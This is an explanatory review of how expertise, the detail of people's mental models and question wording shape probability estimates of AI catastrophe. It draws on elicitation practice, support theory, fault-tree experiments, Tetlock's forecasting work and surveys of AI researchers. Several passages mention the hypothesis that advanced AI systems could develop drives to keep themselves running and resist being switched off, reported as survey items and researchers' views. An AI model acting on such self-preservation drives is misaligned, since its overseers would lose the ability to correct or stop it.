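# How expertise and the detail of an expert's model affect probability estimates of advanced AI risk

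## Expert estimates of AI risk and what makes one extreme

Most published estimates of the risk from advanced AI are opinions expressed as probabilities. Researchers ask AI scientists, forecasters or members of the public how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and the answers range from almost 0% to almost 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from the machine learning researcher Yann LeCun.

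These people's estimates may differ because they know different things, or because some have worked out in detail how a catastrophe would happen while others have only a rough picture. It takes evidence to tell whether this is so, and whether detail pushes estimates up, down or towards the extremes. That evidence is hard to interpret when "expert", "detailed" and "extreme" can each mean more than one thing.

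### Asking for a probability when there are no past cases

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from people when data are too scarce to calculate them. The engineer M. Granger Morgan has run many such exercises on climate and energy questions. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he illustrates the procedure with a colleague who has often driven to the airport at midday. The interviewer asks for the longest the drive could take, and the colleague answers 45 minutes. The interviewer then asks whether it has ever taken longer. The colleague remembers missing a flight after a 60-minute drive and raises the maximum to 65. The interviewer questions the minimum in the same way, then asks for the chance of arriving within various times. The interviewer asks for the best guess last, because people who start with one tend to stay too close to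 it.

Interviewers insist on numerical probabilities because words are too imprecise. When members of a US Environmental Protection Agency science board gave the lowest probability they would call "likely", their answers spanned four orders of magnitude.

The airport interview works because the colleague remembers many drives, but no expert has an AI catastrophe to remember. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor review the classes of past events that forecasters have used instead, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. They argue that we can't learn anything from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The forecasts are also hard to score, because many surveys ask about 2100 and nobody would be left to check a forecast of extinction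 that came true.

For practical purposes, a forecaster's track record on other questions is too weak a test to show whether they inflate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports every probability exactly. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates any smaller risk. For the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule or about a trillion under the Brier score, the two standard ways of scoring probabilities.

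In a reply, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends the numbers, partly because they let others track who predicts AI progress well. They do allow this, but so far those track records have helped little in judging estimates of catastrophe. In 2022, a large tournament put 172 questions about threats to humanity to specialists and skilled forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known outcomes by 2025, and participants' accuracy on them had almost no correlation with how much risk they saw by 2100.

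### What an expert knows

Morgan warns that people can know a great deal about a topic and still have little basis for predicting it, especially when the outcome depends on individual and social behaviour. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on such behaviour, including what companies and governments do, as well as on how the systems work. A domain expert may therefore understand the systems very well but have no particular skill at forecasting a catastrophe.

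Expertise relevant to AI risk includes knowledge of machine learning and knowledge of AI safety. Machine learning concerns how AI systems are built and trained. AI safety concerns how such systems might come to pursue goals their makers did not intend, and what could prevent it. Field surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning and found that people with one kind of knowledge do not reliably have the other. Every respondent knew something about machine learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running. The safety researchers in the sample (only about ten people) knew the safety terms better and the harder machine learning terms less well.

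Superforecasters are generalists who have been among the most accurate forecasters on short-range questions, usually about politics or economics, and they may know no more about neural networks than any other careful reader. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists. Participants thought that good generalists could match domain experts on some estimation tasks, but doubted that this would carry over to highly technical questions about AI. They also said that meaningful estimates need both deep knowledge of a field such as biology or cybersecurity and a good grasp of AI, and that people with both are rare.

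A study of what "experts" believe is therefore not very informative unless it specifies which kind of knowledge the experts were selected for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also points out, in its review of the surveys, that nobody has a track record of predicting the arrival of human-level AI.

### How rich a person's model is

Two people with the same training can still have very different models of the danger. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how professional risk modellers lay out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, then assign a likelihood and a severity to them. Anyone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe has an informal model of this kind in mind. Model richness is the number of factors, steps and pathways in that model, and how connected they are.

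The number of steps in a model and the connections between them need separate treatment because they can push an estimate in different directions. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, gives an example. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the race into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%. Trump won, and Silver later accepted that the figure had been far too low. In titotal's view, the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages, because a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones is also more likely to survive the later ones. If the stages had been perfectly correlated, so that passing one meant passing all, the same six figures would have given 50%.

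The effect of adding detail to a model also depends on what is added. Adding steps that must all happen lowers the estimated probability of disaster, while adding pathways that could each cause disaster alone raises it. For example, five independent pathways with a 2% chance each give a total probability of 9.6%. There is therefore no reason to expect more detailed models to give generally higher or lower estimates.

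Connections between quantities are also harder to supply, because there can be so many. Jackson and colleagues note that five quantities make ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten quantities make forty-five. Most current AI risk models assume no correlation.

Psychologists met the same problem when they studied how strongly people approve or disapprove of things. Some found that experts judge more moderately than novices, and others found that they judge more extremely. *The Relationship Between Expertise and Evaluative Extremity* (Brauer, Chambres and colleagues, 2004) describes an earlier attempt to reconcile these results. When a person sees a thing's attributes as independent, considering more of them tends to reveal both good and bad points, so the judgment becomes more moderate. When the attributes seem to go together, each additional one reinforces the others, and the judgment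 becomes more extreme. These studies measured liking rather than probability, so they apply to risk estimates only by analogy. Still, they give some reason to record how the parts of an expert's model are connected, as well as how many there are.

No study appears to have directly measured how detailed people's models of AI risk were before they estimated that risk. Researchers have relied on indirect measures, such as familiarity with technical terms, job title, or whether respondents had to fill in a chain of steps. These measures are not interchangeable, because a person can recognise every term in the safety literature and still base an estimate on a single intuition.

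### Level and extremity

In the technical sense, the extremity of an AI risk estimate is its distance from a stated reference point, measured on a particular scale. In ordinary talk, an "extreme" view of AI risk usually means a high estimate, which is a matter of level, or how large the probability is.

Percentages make small probabilities hard to compare. On a chart from 0% to 100%, estimates of 1% and 0.1% nearly overlap, even though one is ten times the other. Statisticians often convert a probability *p* into log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds that fall without limit as *p* approaches 0. On this scale, 1% is −4.6 and 0.1% is −6.9.

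A follow-up to the 2022 tournament brought together a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics, and asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The worried group ended with a median of 20% and the sceptics with a median of 0.12%. The odds for 20% are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The natural logarithm of the odds is about −1.4 for 20% and about −6.7 for 0.12%. Which estimate is more extreme depends on the probability they are measured from.

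| Reference point | Distance of 20%, in log-odds | Distance of 0.12%, in log-odds | More extreme estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 6.7 | 0.12% |
| A group median of 3% | 2.1 | 3.2 | 0.12% |
| A base rate of one in a million | 12.4 | 7.1 | 20% |

The one-in-a-million rate only illustrates a historical base rate near zero. A base rate of exactly zero would not work, because its log-odds are minus infinity and every estimate would be infinitely far from it. In log-odds, the two estimates are equally far from a reference point of about 1.7%. The sceptics are more extreme relative to any higher reference point, and the worried group is more extreme relative to any lower one. In percentage points, the two estimates are equally far from about 10%, so with a reference point of 5%, the sceptics are more extreme in log-odds but the worried group is more extreme in percentage points.

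The forecasting literature has no agreed reference point for measuring how extreme a probability is. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) defines *extremizing* a forecast as moving it away from one half, towards zero or one. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) instead measures extremeness from the base rate. In its example, it rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days, so a forecast of 40% is more extreme than one of 30%. Measured from one half, the 40% forecast would be less extreme. A claim that experts, or people with detailed models, give "more extreme" probabilities of AI catastrophe is therefore ambiguous unless its author states the reference point.

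### Spread, gaps and coherence

Studies of AI risk estimates measure several different things, and a finding about one may not hold for the others. Spread is disagreement within a group. Narayanan and Kapoor quote figures from the 2022 tournament in which the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a spread of 4.0 in log-odds. A gap is the difference between two groups' typical estimates. In one project these were 20% and 0.12%, a gap of 5.3 in log-odds, but the organisers had recruited people because they disagreed, so this figure doesn't show the usual gap between specialists and generalists.

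Coherence is about whether one person's estimates agree with each other. A direct estimate is a single probability for the final outcome, while a decomposed estimate is calculated from separate answers about the steps or pathways that lead to it. If someone directly estimates 10% but their steps multiply to 1%, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong, but the arithmetic doesn't show which. The person may have left out a pathway, treated linked steps as independent, as Silver did, or chosen the 10% without any basis.

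### Why two groups might differ

If people who know more about AI safety give higher estimates of AI risk, their knowledge may have raised their estimates. Or they may have learned about AI safety because they were already worried. The difference may also come from how the question was worded, if the groups answered different versions or interpreted the same one differently.

A small survey from March 2026 shows all three. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience at a Harvard book talk on the case that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and matched the answers of 89 people from before and after. Respondents estimated the probability of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among the 15 who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a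 lower one. Among ten self-described experts, two gave a lower probability and none gave a higher one. We would expect this pattern if arguments move people who haven't heard them before. However, the study had no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. People who have just listened to a persuasive talk may also feel some pressure to agree with it, even in an anonymous poll.

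The audience's answers before the talk already reflected selection, since people who come out in the evening for a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not a random sample. Their median answer fell in the 40–60% band, while AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the same process in whole professions: people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people already worried about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Kestin and Soares mention that career choice might instead bias AI researchers towards low estimates, and someone who thought the work likely to end in disaster might well choose other work. Both sides are guessing about the direction of the bias.

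The surveys also worded the question differently. The Harvard version told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded and had them choose from seven bands, whereas the researchers had typed in a number. It is impossible to tell from these data how much of the gap between 5% and 50% comes from these differences, and the two or more years between the surveys make it harder still.

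A test alongside the 2022 tournament, which titotal quotes, suggests that the form of a question can greatly affect the answer. When asked for a percentage, college graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. In a follow-up survey, the researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to complete "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, a drop of about 13 in log-odds, which is two and a half times the gap between the worried group and the sceptics. Because the researchers introduced the examples and the new format together, their effects can't be separated. The respondents were also members of the public, and specialists' answers may well vary less with how the question is asked.

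## Earlier experiments on detailed models, expertise and judged probability

Long before anyone surveyed AI researchers, psychologists found that the way a question describes an event changes how likely people think the event is. Many of their experiments asked about cars, patients or elections, which have real frequencies or outcomes to compare the answers with, and a few gave the same task to experts and lay people. This research includes the most direct tests of whether a more detailed picture of an event makes it seem more likely, though none of it is about AI.

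### A fault tree with branches missing

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with broad types of failure as branches and specific causes beneath them. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed college students a tree for a car that won't start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Other students did the same with a tree without three of the named branches.

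Cars still fail in those ways when the diagram leaves them out, so students who kept the missing causes in mind would have moved those causes' whole share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears*, a later chapter by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), gives figures showing that the students moved only a small part of it. The researchers also gave the task to professional car mechanics.

| Participants | Branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | "Other" if nothing were forgotten | Part of the missing share recovered |
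|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, although they recovered more than twice as much of the missing share as the students who saw the same pruned tree. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so it is hard to say how large their advantage was. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports a similar pattern in later experiments. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate than people who knew less, but they still gave too little probability to the missing causes.

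In this task the shares had to add up to 100, so pruning the tree could only move probability from one cause to another. A second study came closer to the question in AI risk surveys, because the researchers also asked how likely a starting failure was from any cause. People who had seen a pruned tree gave a lower probability than people who had seen the full one. Listing more causes beneath the existing branches had only small effects, but splitting a branch in two made that part of the tree seem more important.

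Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people neglect missing branches. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which causes belong under which label, or may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important.

Letting people list the causes of failure themselves can also distort their estimates. In the 2000 experiments, people who had to think of many causes gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to think of only a few. They seem to have taken the difficulty of finding many causes as a sign that few were left. People with less knowledge relied on how easily causes came to mind, while those with more knowledge relied on the causes they had recalled.

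### Why unpacking raises a probability

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler put forward a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description, or hypothesis, has a certain amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. If exactly one of two hypotheses A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

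P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for each.

Unpacking a hypothesis means listing the separate ways in which it could be true. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, use the example of homicide, H, where the killer is either an acquaintance, Ha, or a stranger, Hs. The theory's central inequality is

s(H) ≤ s(Ha or Hs) ≤ s(Ha) + s(Hs)

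The first term is the support for plain "homicide". The middle term is the support for "homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger", judged as one hypothesis, and the last is the sum of the supports for the two kinds of homicide, judged separately. All three terms describe the same event. Suppose, using invented numbers, that all other causes of death have a support of 6. If plain "homicide" has a support of 3, its judged probability is 3/9, or 33%. If spelling out the two kinds raises the support to 3.5, the probability becomes 37%, and if each kind has a support of 2 on its own, using the sum gives 40%.

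A list may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* gives the example of someone who overlooks a hung jury when thinking about the alternatives to a guilty verdict. A list can also draw more attention to possibilities people already had in mind.

Doctors also judge a set of possibilities to be more likely when more of them are listed separately. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. "None of the above" received 50% on average with the short list, while the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together received 69% with the long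 one. The average for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

In another test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die later but within a year, live for between one and ten years, or live longer than that. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. All four averages were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

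The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Of 149 medical students who read the same case, half judged how likely the man was to survive his stay in hospital and half judged how likely he was to die there. Their average estimates were 78% and 21%. Support theory predicts this, but it also predicts that listing specific ways either outcome could happen would change both figures. So someone who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance and its absence 90% is being consistent, but may not have thought hard about either. Listing ways AI could cause a catastrophe should raise the 10%, and listing ways people could prevent one should lower it. Someone with a detailed model of AI risk could therefore give a low estimate if most of the detail is about what would stop a catastrophe.

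Some evidence leads people to judge several incompatible hypotheses more probable at once. Koehler and colleagues told 115 Stanford students and staff about social science students who had each taken a certain course, and asked how likely each was to be majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but only seven participants had totals of 100% or less. The totals were higher for courses typical of social science, such as statistics, than for atypical ones, such as physics.

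The researchers' explanation is that people examine the alternatives less carefully when the hypothesis in front of them already looks strong. In their model, people multiply the combined support for the alternatives to A by a factor

w = 1 − b·s(A)

where b is a positive constant. Suppose that each of the four majors has a support of 1 and b is 0.2. The alternatives then count for 80% of their real support, so each major gets 1/(1 + 0.8 × 3), or 29%, and the total is 118%. If new evidence doubles the support for all four, w falls to 0.6. Each major now gets 2/(2 + 0.6 × 6), or 36%, and the total is 143%, although the evidence has done nothing to favour one major over another. News of more capable AI systems might work like this, making several accounts of the future more believable at the same time, whether they end well or badly.

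Researchers have often found unpacking effects since then. Karmarkar (2022) lists studies of financial audits, product failures and trials, and *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* reports that lawyers, too, gave higher probabilities to outcomes described in more detail. But the effect depends on which examples are listed. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found no effect from listing typical examples and lower estimates from listing atypical ones. For instance, people may think a death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" is less likely than a death from "disease".

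Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski also failed to find that unpacking raises probabilities. They suggest that people who read a general description already picture a typical case, so naming that case adds nothing, and naming odd cases draws attention to weak ones. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found conditions in which the probabilities people gave for all the possible outcomes added up to less than 100%. A list of far-fetched ways for AI to end civilisation might therefore make people less worried.

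### Steps that must all happen

Adding a condition to an event can't make it more likely. If one event has a 30% chance, and a second has a 50% chance once the first has happened, the chance of both is 15%. Yet people often judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of them alone, which is known as the conjunction effect.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested two groups of professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the next year. The geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. Their geometric mean was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the first group's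 question also covered every case in which both events happened. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the story easier to believe.

An extra step can raise a direct estimate by making the story more convincing, but it can lower an estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Three steps with an 80% chance each give a product of 51%, six give 26% and ten give 11%. This is the basis of the objection that splitting an AI risk argument into many stages makes catastrophe look unlikely.

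Dividing a step doesn't have to lower a decomposed estimate. A person who gives one step a 64% chance and then splits it in two could give each half 80%, and the product would still be 64%. If they give each half 70% instead, the product is 49%. They may have noticed a condition they had overlooked, which is a good reason for a lower estimate, or they may not have raised the numbers enough to allow for the smaller steps.

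### Experts with one theory and experts with many

A researcher gave the people in these experiments their extra detail, but experts build up their own over many years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how well such experts forecast for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people whose professions included commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected their forecasts for almost 20 years. According to Collins, they typically rated three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

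In a separate review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins notes that the experts did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. But subject knowledge increased the experts' confidence more than their accuracy. Experts with longer experience were no more accurate than other experts, and neither were those forecasting in their own field.

The experts' style of thinking made more difference. Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who applied one big theory to almost everything, from foxes, who drew on many partial theories and changed their minds more readily. The foxes forecast better. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks (2007), hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions, and worse than amateurs who followed the news. Foxes did slightly better when forecasting in their own field, while hedgehogs did worse there, most of all over the long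 range. One plausible reason is that people with a single theory can use extra knowledge to explain away whatever doesn't fit it.

LeCompte writes in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, that hedgehogs also predicted change too often. That might count against confident predictions of an AI catastrophe, since few changes would be larger. However, a hedgehog's single big theory can also be that technology never changes as much as people fear, and the finding doesn't show who the hedgehogs are in the AI debate. Tetlock also sorted experts by how they thought, not by how many factors they considered, and a hedgehog's theory can be very detailed.

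Tetlock's results also give a reason to be careful with the most widely quoted estimates. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that the media favour confident pundits with a powerful story, and that such pundits are on average worse forecasters than duller, more balanced ones. If the same is true of AI, the best-known probabilities of catastrophe will tend to come from people with strong theories, on either side.

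Foxes did worse than hedgehogs when Tetlock asked experts to work through detailed scenarios for a country's future, such as the ways Canada might break up or hold together. Afterwards, the probabilities the experts gave to the different possible futures added up to more than one, as with the physicians in Tel Aviv, and the foxes' probabilities became more inflated than the hedgehogs'. Foxes could see how almost any scenario might happen, including those a hedgehog would dismiss for not fitting a theory. This habit made foxes better forecasters in general, but here it led them to give too much probability to too many scenarios.

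### When complex knowledge moderates a judgment

Tetlock's hedgehogs tended to be both confident and inaccurate. The social psychologist Patricia Linville had earlier studied how complex knowledge affects the strength of a judgment. In her theory, as Jussim and colleagues (1987) explain it, people spend more time with members of their own group than with outsiders, and so learn to describe their own group along more dimensions. This should make their judgments of that group more moderate.

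In an experiment that Linville and Edward Jones published in 1980, white students rated a strong law school application more favourably when the applicant was black than when the applicant was white, and a weak application less favourably. In 1982 Linville reported that people who thought about more features of some chocolate chip cookies rated them less extremely. Because the cookie experiment changed how many features people considered, it is harder to attribute the result to feelings about race.

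A meta-analysis by Bettencourt and colleagues (2015) found considerable support for Linville's theory, within limits. It also found considerable support for two rival theories, one that people react strongly to anyone who defies their expectations, and the other that they judge members of their own group in ways that protect the group's image. Neither rival theory depends on the judge having a simple picture of the person.

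Charles Judd and Cynthia Lusk argued in 1984 that considering more dimensions makes a judgment more moderate if the dimensions are independent and more extreme if they are correlated. To check the first claim with arithmetic, suppose each feature of an object counts as +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a person's verdict is the average. With one feature, the verdict is always 1 away from neutral. With three independent features, the average distance falls to 0.5, and with five to 0.375.

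Averaging alone does not explain the second half, because if all the features agree, their average stays exactly 1 from neutral, however many there are. The judgment can get more extreme only if the person adds each agreeing feature to the rest as further evidence. People do something like this when they update a probability. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance of AI catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then hears three arguments that would each triple the odds. If the arguments are independent, the odds rise to 3 to 1, or 75%. If all three are the same argument reworded, they should triple the odds only once, giving 25%. Similarly, three arguments that each cut the odds to a third would lower the probability from 10% to 0.4% if counted separately, but only to 3.6% if counted as one.

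So connected beliefs can move an estimate up or down from its starting point. Part of that movement may come from counting the same evidence more than once, but it may also be justified, because facts that fit together can be better evidence than the same facts in isolation. We can't tell which of these happened from how extreme the estimate is.

In 1988 Lusk and Judd found that people with more political expertise gave more extreme evaluations, the opposite of what Linville's work suggests. Brauer and colleagues conclude from such conflicting results that a finding about experts in one domain may not apply to experts in another. For example, AI safety specialists and machine learning engineers might organise their knowledge so differently that more expertise has opposite effects on the two groups.

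### Asking people to explain how something works

People whose strong opinions rest on a sketchy model may moderate them when asked to spell the model out. Philip Fernbach and colleagues tested this in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013). They asked Americans for their views on policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and how well they understood those policies. After trying to explain, step by step, how a policy would produce its effects, participants rated their understanding lower and their views became more moderate. Listing reasons for their position didn't moderate their views in the same way.

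The part about moderation has not held up well. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three preregistered replications in 2021, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again said they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions stayed about as extreme as before. Asking someone for a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe may therefore show both the interviewer and the person how much of a model the person has, but there is little reason to expect it to move the person's probability estimate towards the middle. The evidence is also indirect, because both teams measured how strongly people supported a policy, not how probable they thought an event was.

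### What these findings predict for AI risk

People who have more alternative pathways to catastrophe in mind should give higher probability estimates, provided they find the pathways believable. This should hold for direct estimates because of unpacking, and for decomposed estimates because each independent pathway adds some probability. People with a detailed picture of how safety measures would work should give lower estimates.

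The experiments also give a rough idea of how large such effects might be. Unpacking "none of the above" raised the probability that the Stanford doctors gave it from 50% to 69%, a change of 0.8 in log-odds. The students who saw pruned fault trees underestimated the share of "all other problems" by about 1.7 on the same scale. In the project that followed the 2022 tournament, the worried group and the sceptics differed by 5.3. Unless unpacking affects very small probabilities much more strongly, differences in how many pathways people think of would explain only part of a gap like that.

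When someone multiplies the probabilities of a model's necessary steps, a model with more steps should give a lower estimate. Someone who has the same steps in mind but estimates the overall probability directly might not give a lower number, and could give a higher one if the steps make a good story. Researchers could test this by collecting both kinds of estimate from the same people and checking whether the difference between them grows with the number of steps.

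Tightly connected beliefs should make people's probability estimates more extreme, in whichever direction they already lean. Someone may believe that AI systems will seek power, that companies will ignore the warning signs and that governments will react too late, all because of one general view that it is hard to control something more intelligent than oneself. Someone else may reject all three claims because of one general view that technology changes the world slowly. These two people should end up further apart than two people who settled each question separately. If connections between beliefs matter more than the amount of detail, the people who know most about the arguments for AI risk should disagree with each other more than newcomers do, even if the two groups have the same median estimate.

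## Surveys that compare AI researchers by how much they know about AI risk

Two surveys of AI researchers come close to testing whether people with richer models of AI risk think the risk is higher, though neither asked respondents to describe their models. The larger one, by the research group AI Impacts, asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Field's survey asked how well they knew terms from the AI safety literature. On average, respondents who had thought more about these impacts or knew the terms better were more worried, but the difference is smaller and harder to interpret than the most striking figures suggest.

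### Researchers who had thought more about the subject

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of a survey by AI Impacts. In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and offered them $50 to take part. 2,778 people did, or 15% of those with working addresses. Respondents rated how much they had thought about the subject on a five-point scale, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey gives in full. The lowest answer was for people who couldn't remember thinking about it at all. People who had thought enough to have their own views were meant to choose "a lot", and those with a particular interest in the subject "a great deal".

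Respondents also had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| | Little or very little thought (621 people) | A lot or a great deal of thought (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an extremely good outcome more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
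| Gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for an extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |
| Median for an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |

According to the first two rows, people who had thought more were twice as likely to see a substantial risk of disaster. But those rows contradict the medians, which come from another table in the same paper, because a group's median can't be 5% if 71% of the group gave more than 10%. The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), which has the same title, contains the same contradiction.

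The 71% also doesn't fit the survey's overall result. It would mean that about 1,000 people in these two groups put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Only about 1,020 people in the whole survey put it at 10% or more, so almost none of the other 970 respondents could have given an estimate that high.

Most likely, someone swapped the 41% and the 71%, and the shares include people who answered exactly 10%. The figures for an extremely bad outcome would then be 34% and 41%, which fit both the medians and the overall total. They also fit AI Impacts' FAQ, which describes the answers of people who had thought more as "similar and somewhat higher". The anonymised responses are public through AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so anyone can check this, but it would be unwise to rely on the 71% until someone does.

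A separate question about extinction gives a safer comparison. The median was 9% among people who had thought a lot and 5% among those who had thought little, a difference of 0.6 in log-odds. That difference is about an eighth of the gap between the worried group and the sceptics in the project that followed the 2022 tournament.

General experience in AI seems to matter even less, and may lower estimates rather than raise them. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those who had spent 20 years or more in their current field. The figure was 62% for people with at least 100 citations and 56% for those with at least 10,000. The median estimate for extinction was 5% among both academics and industry researchers.

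### How much the wording matters

Each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. All three versions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
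| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second version should have received lower estimates than the other version without a time limit. Instead it received the highest estimates, as it had in 2022. This resembles the conjunction effect in the forecasters' answers about an invasion of Poland.

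A difference of a few words in the question changed the median from 5% to 10%. That is 0.7 in log-odds, slightly more than the difference between people who had thought a lot and people who had thought little. Medians can exaggerate such differences because many people answer in round numbers, and the means differ less.

When the same respondents divided 100% between five outcomes, they gave an extremely bad outcome a mean of only 9%. That category should include extinction and any equally bad disaster, so its mean should be at least as high as the means in the table. Support theory probably explains the lower mean, since this question listed the alternatives and the extinction questions didn't.

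### Researchers who know the terms

AI Impacts asked 671 AI researchers how far concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Field, by contrast, suggests that some experts are sceptical about these risks because they don't know the research on AI safety.

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. About 10% responded. Respondents rated how well they knew four AI safety terms and four machine learning terms. They also rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

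The answers formed two clusters of belief. People who thought that future AI systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this cluster "AI as a controllable tool". People who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, a cluster Field calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Field describes these as two distinct worldviews, but the evidence is correlations between statements, which would look much the same if people were spread evenly between the two views.

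Safety researchers differed from the other groups on some statements much more than on others.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
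| Existing machine learning methods can produce it | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
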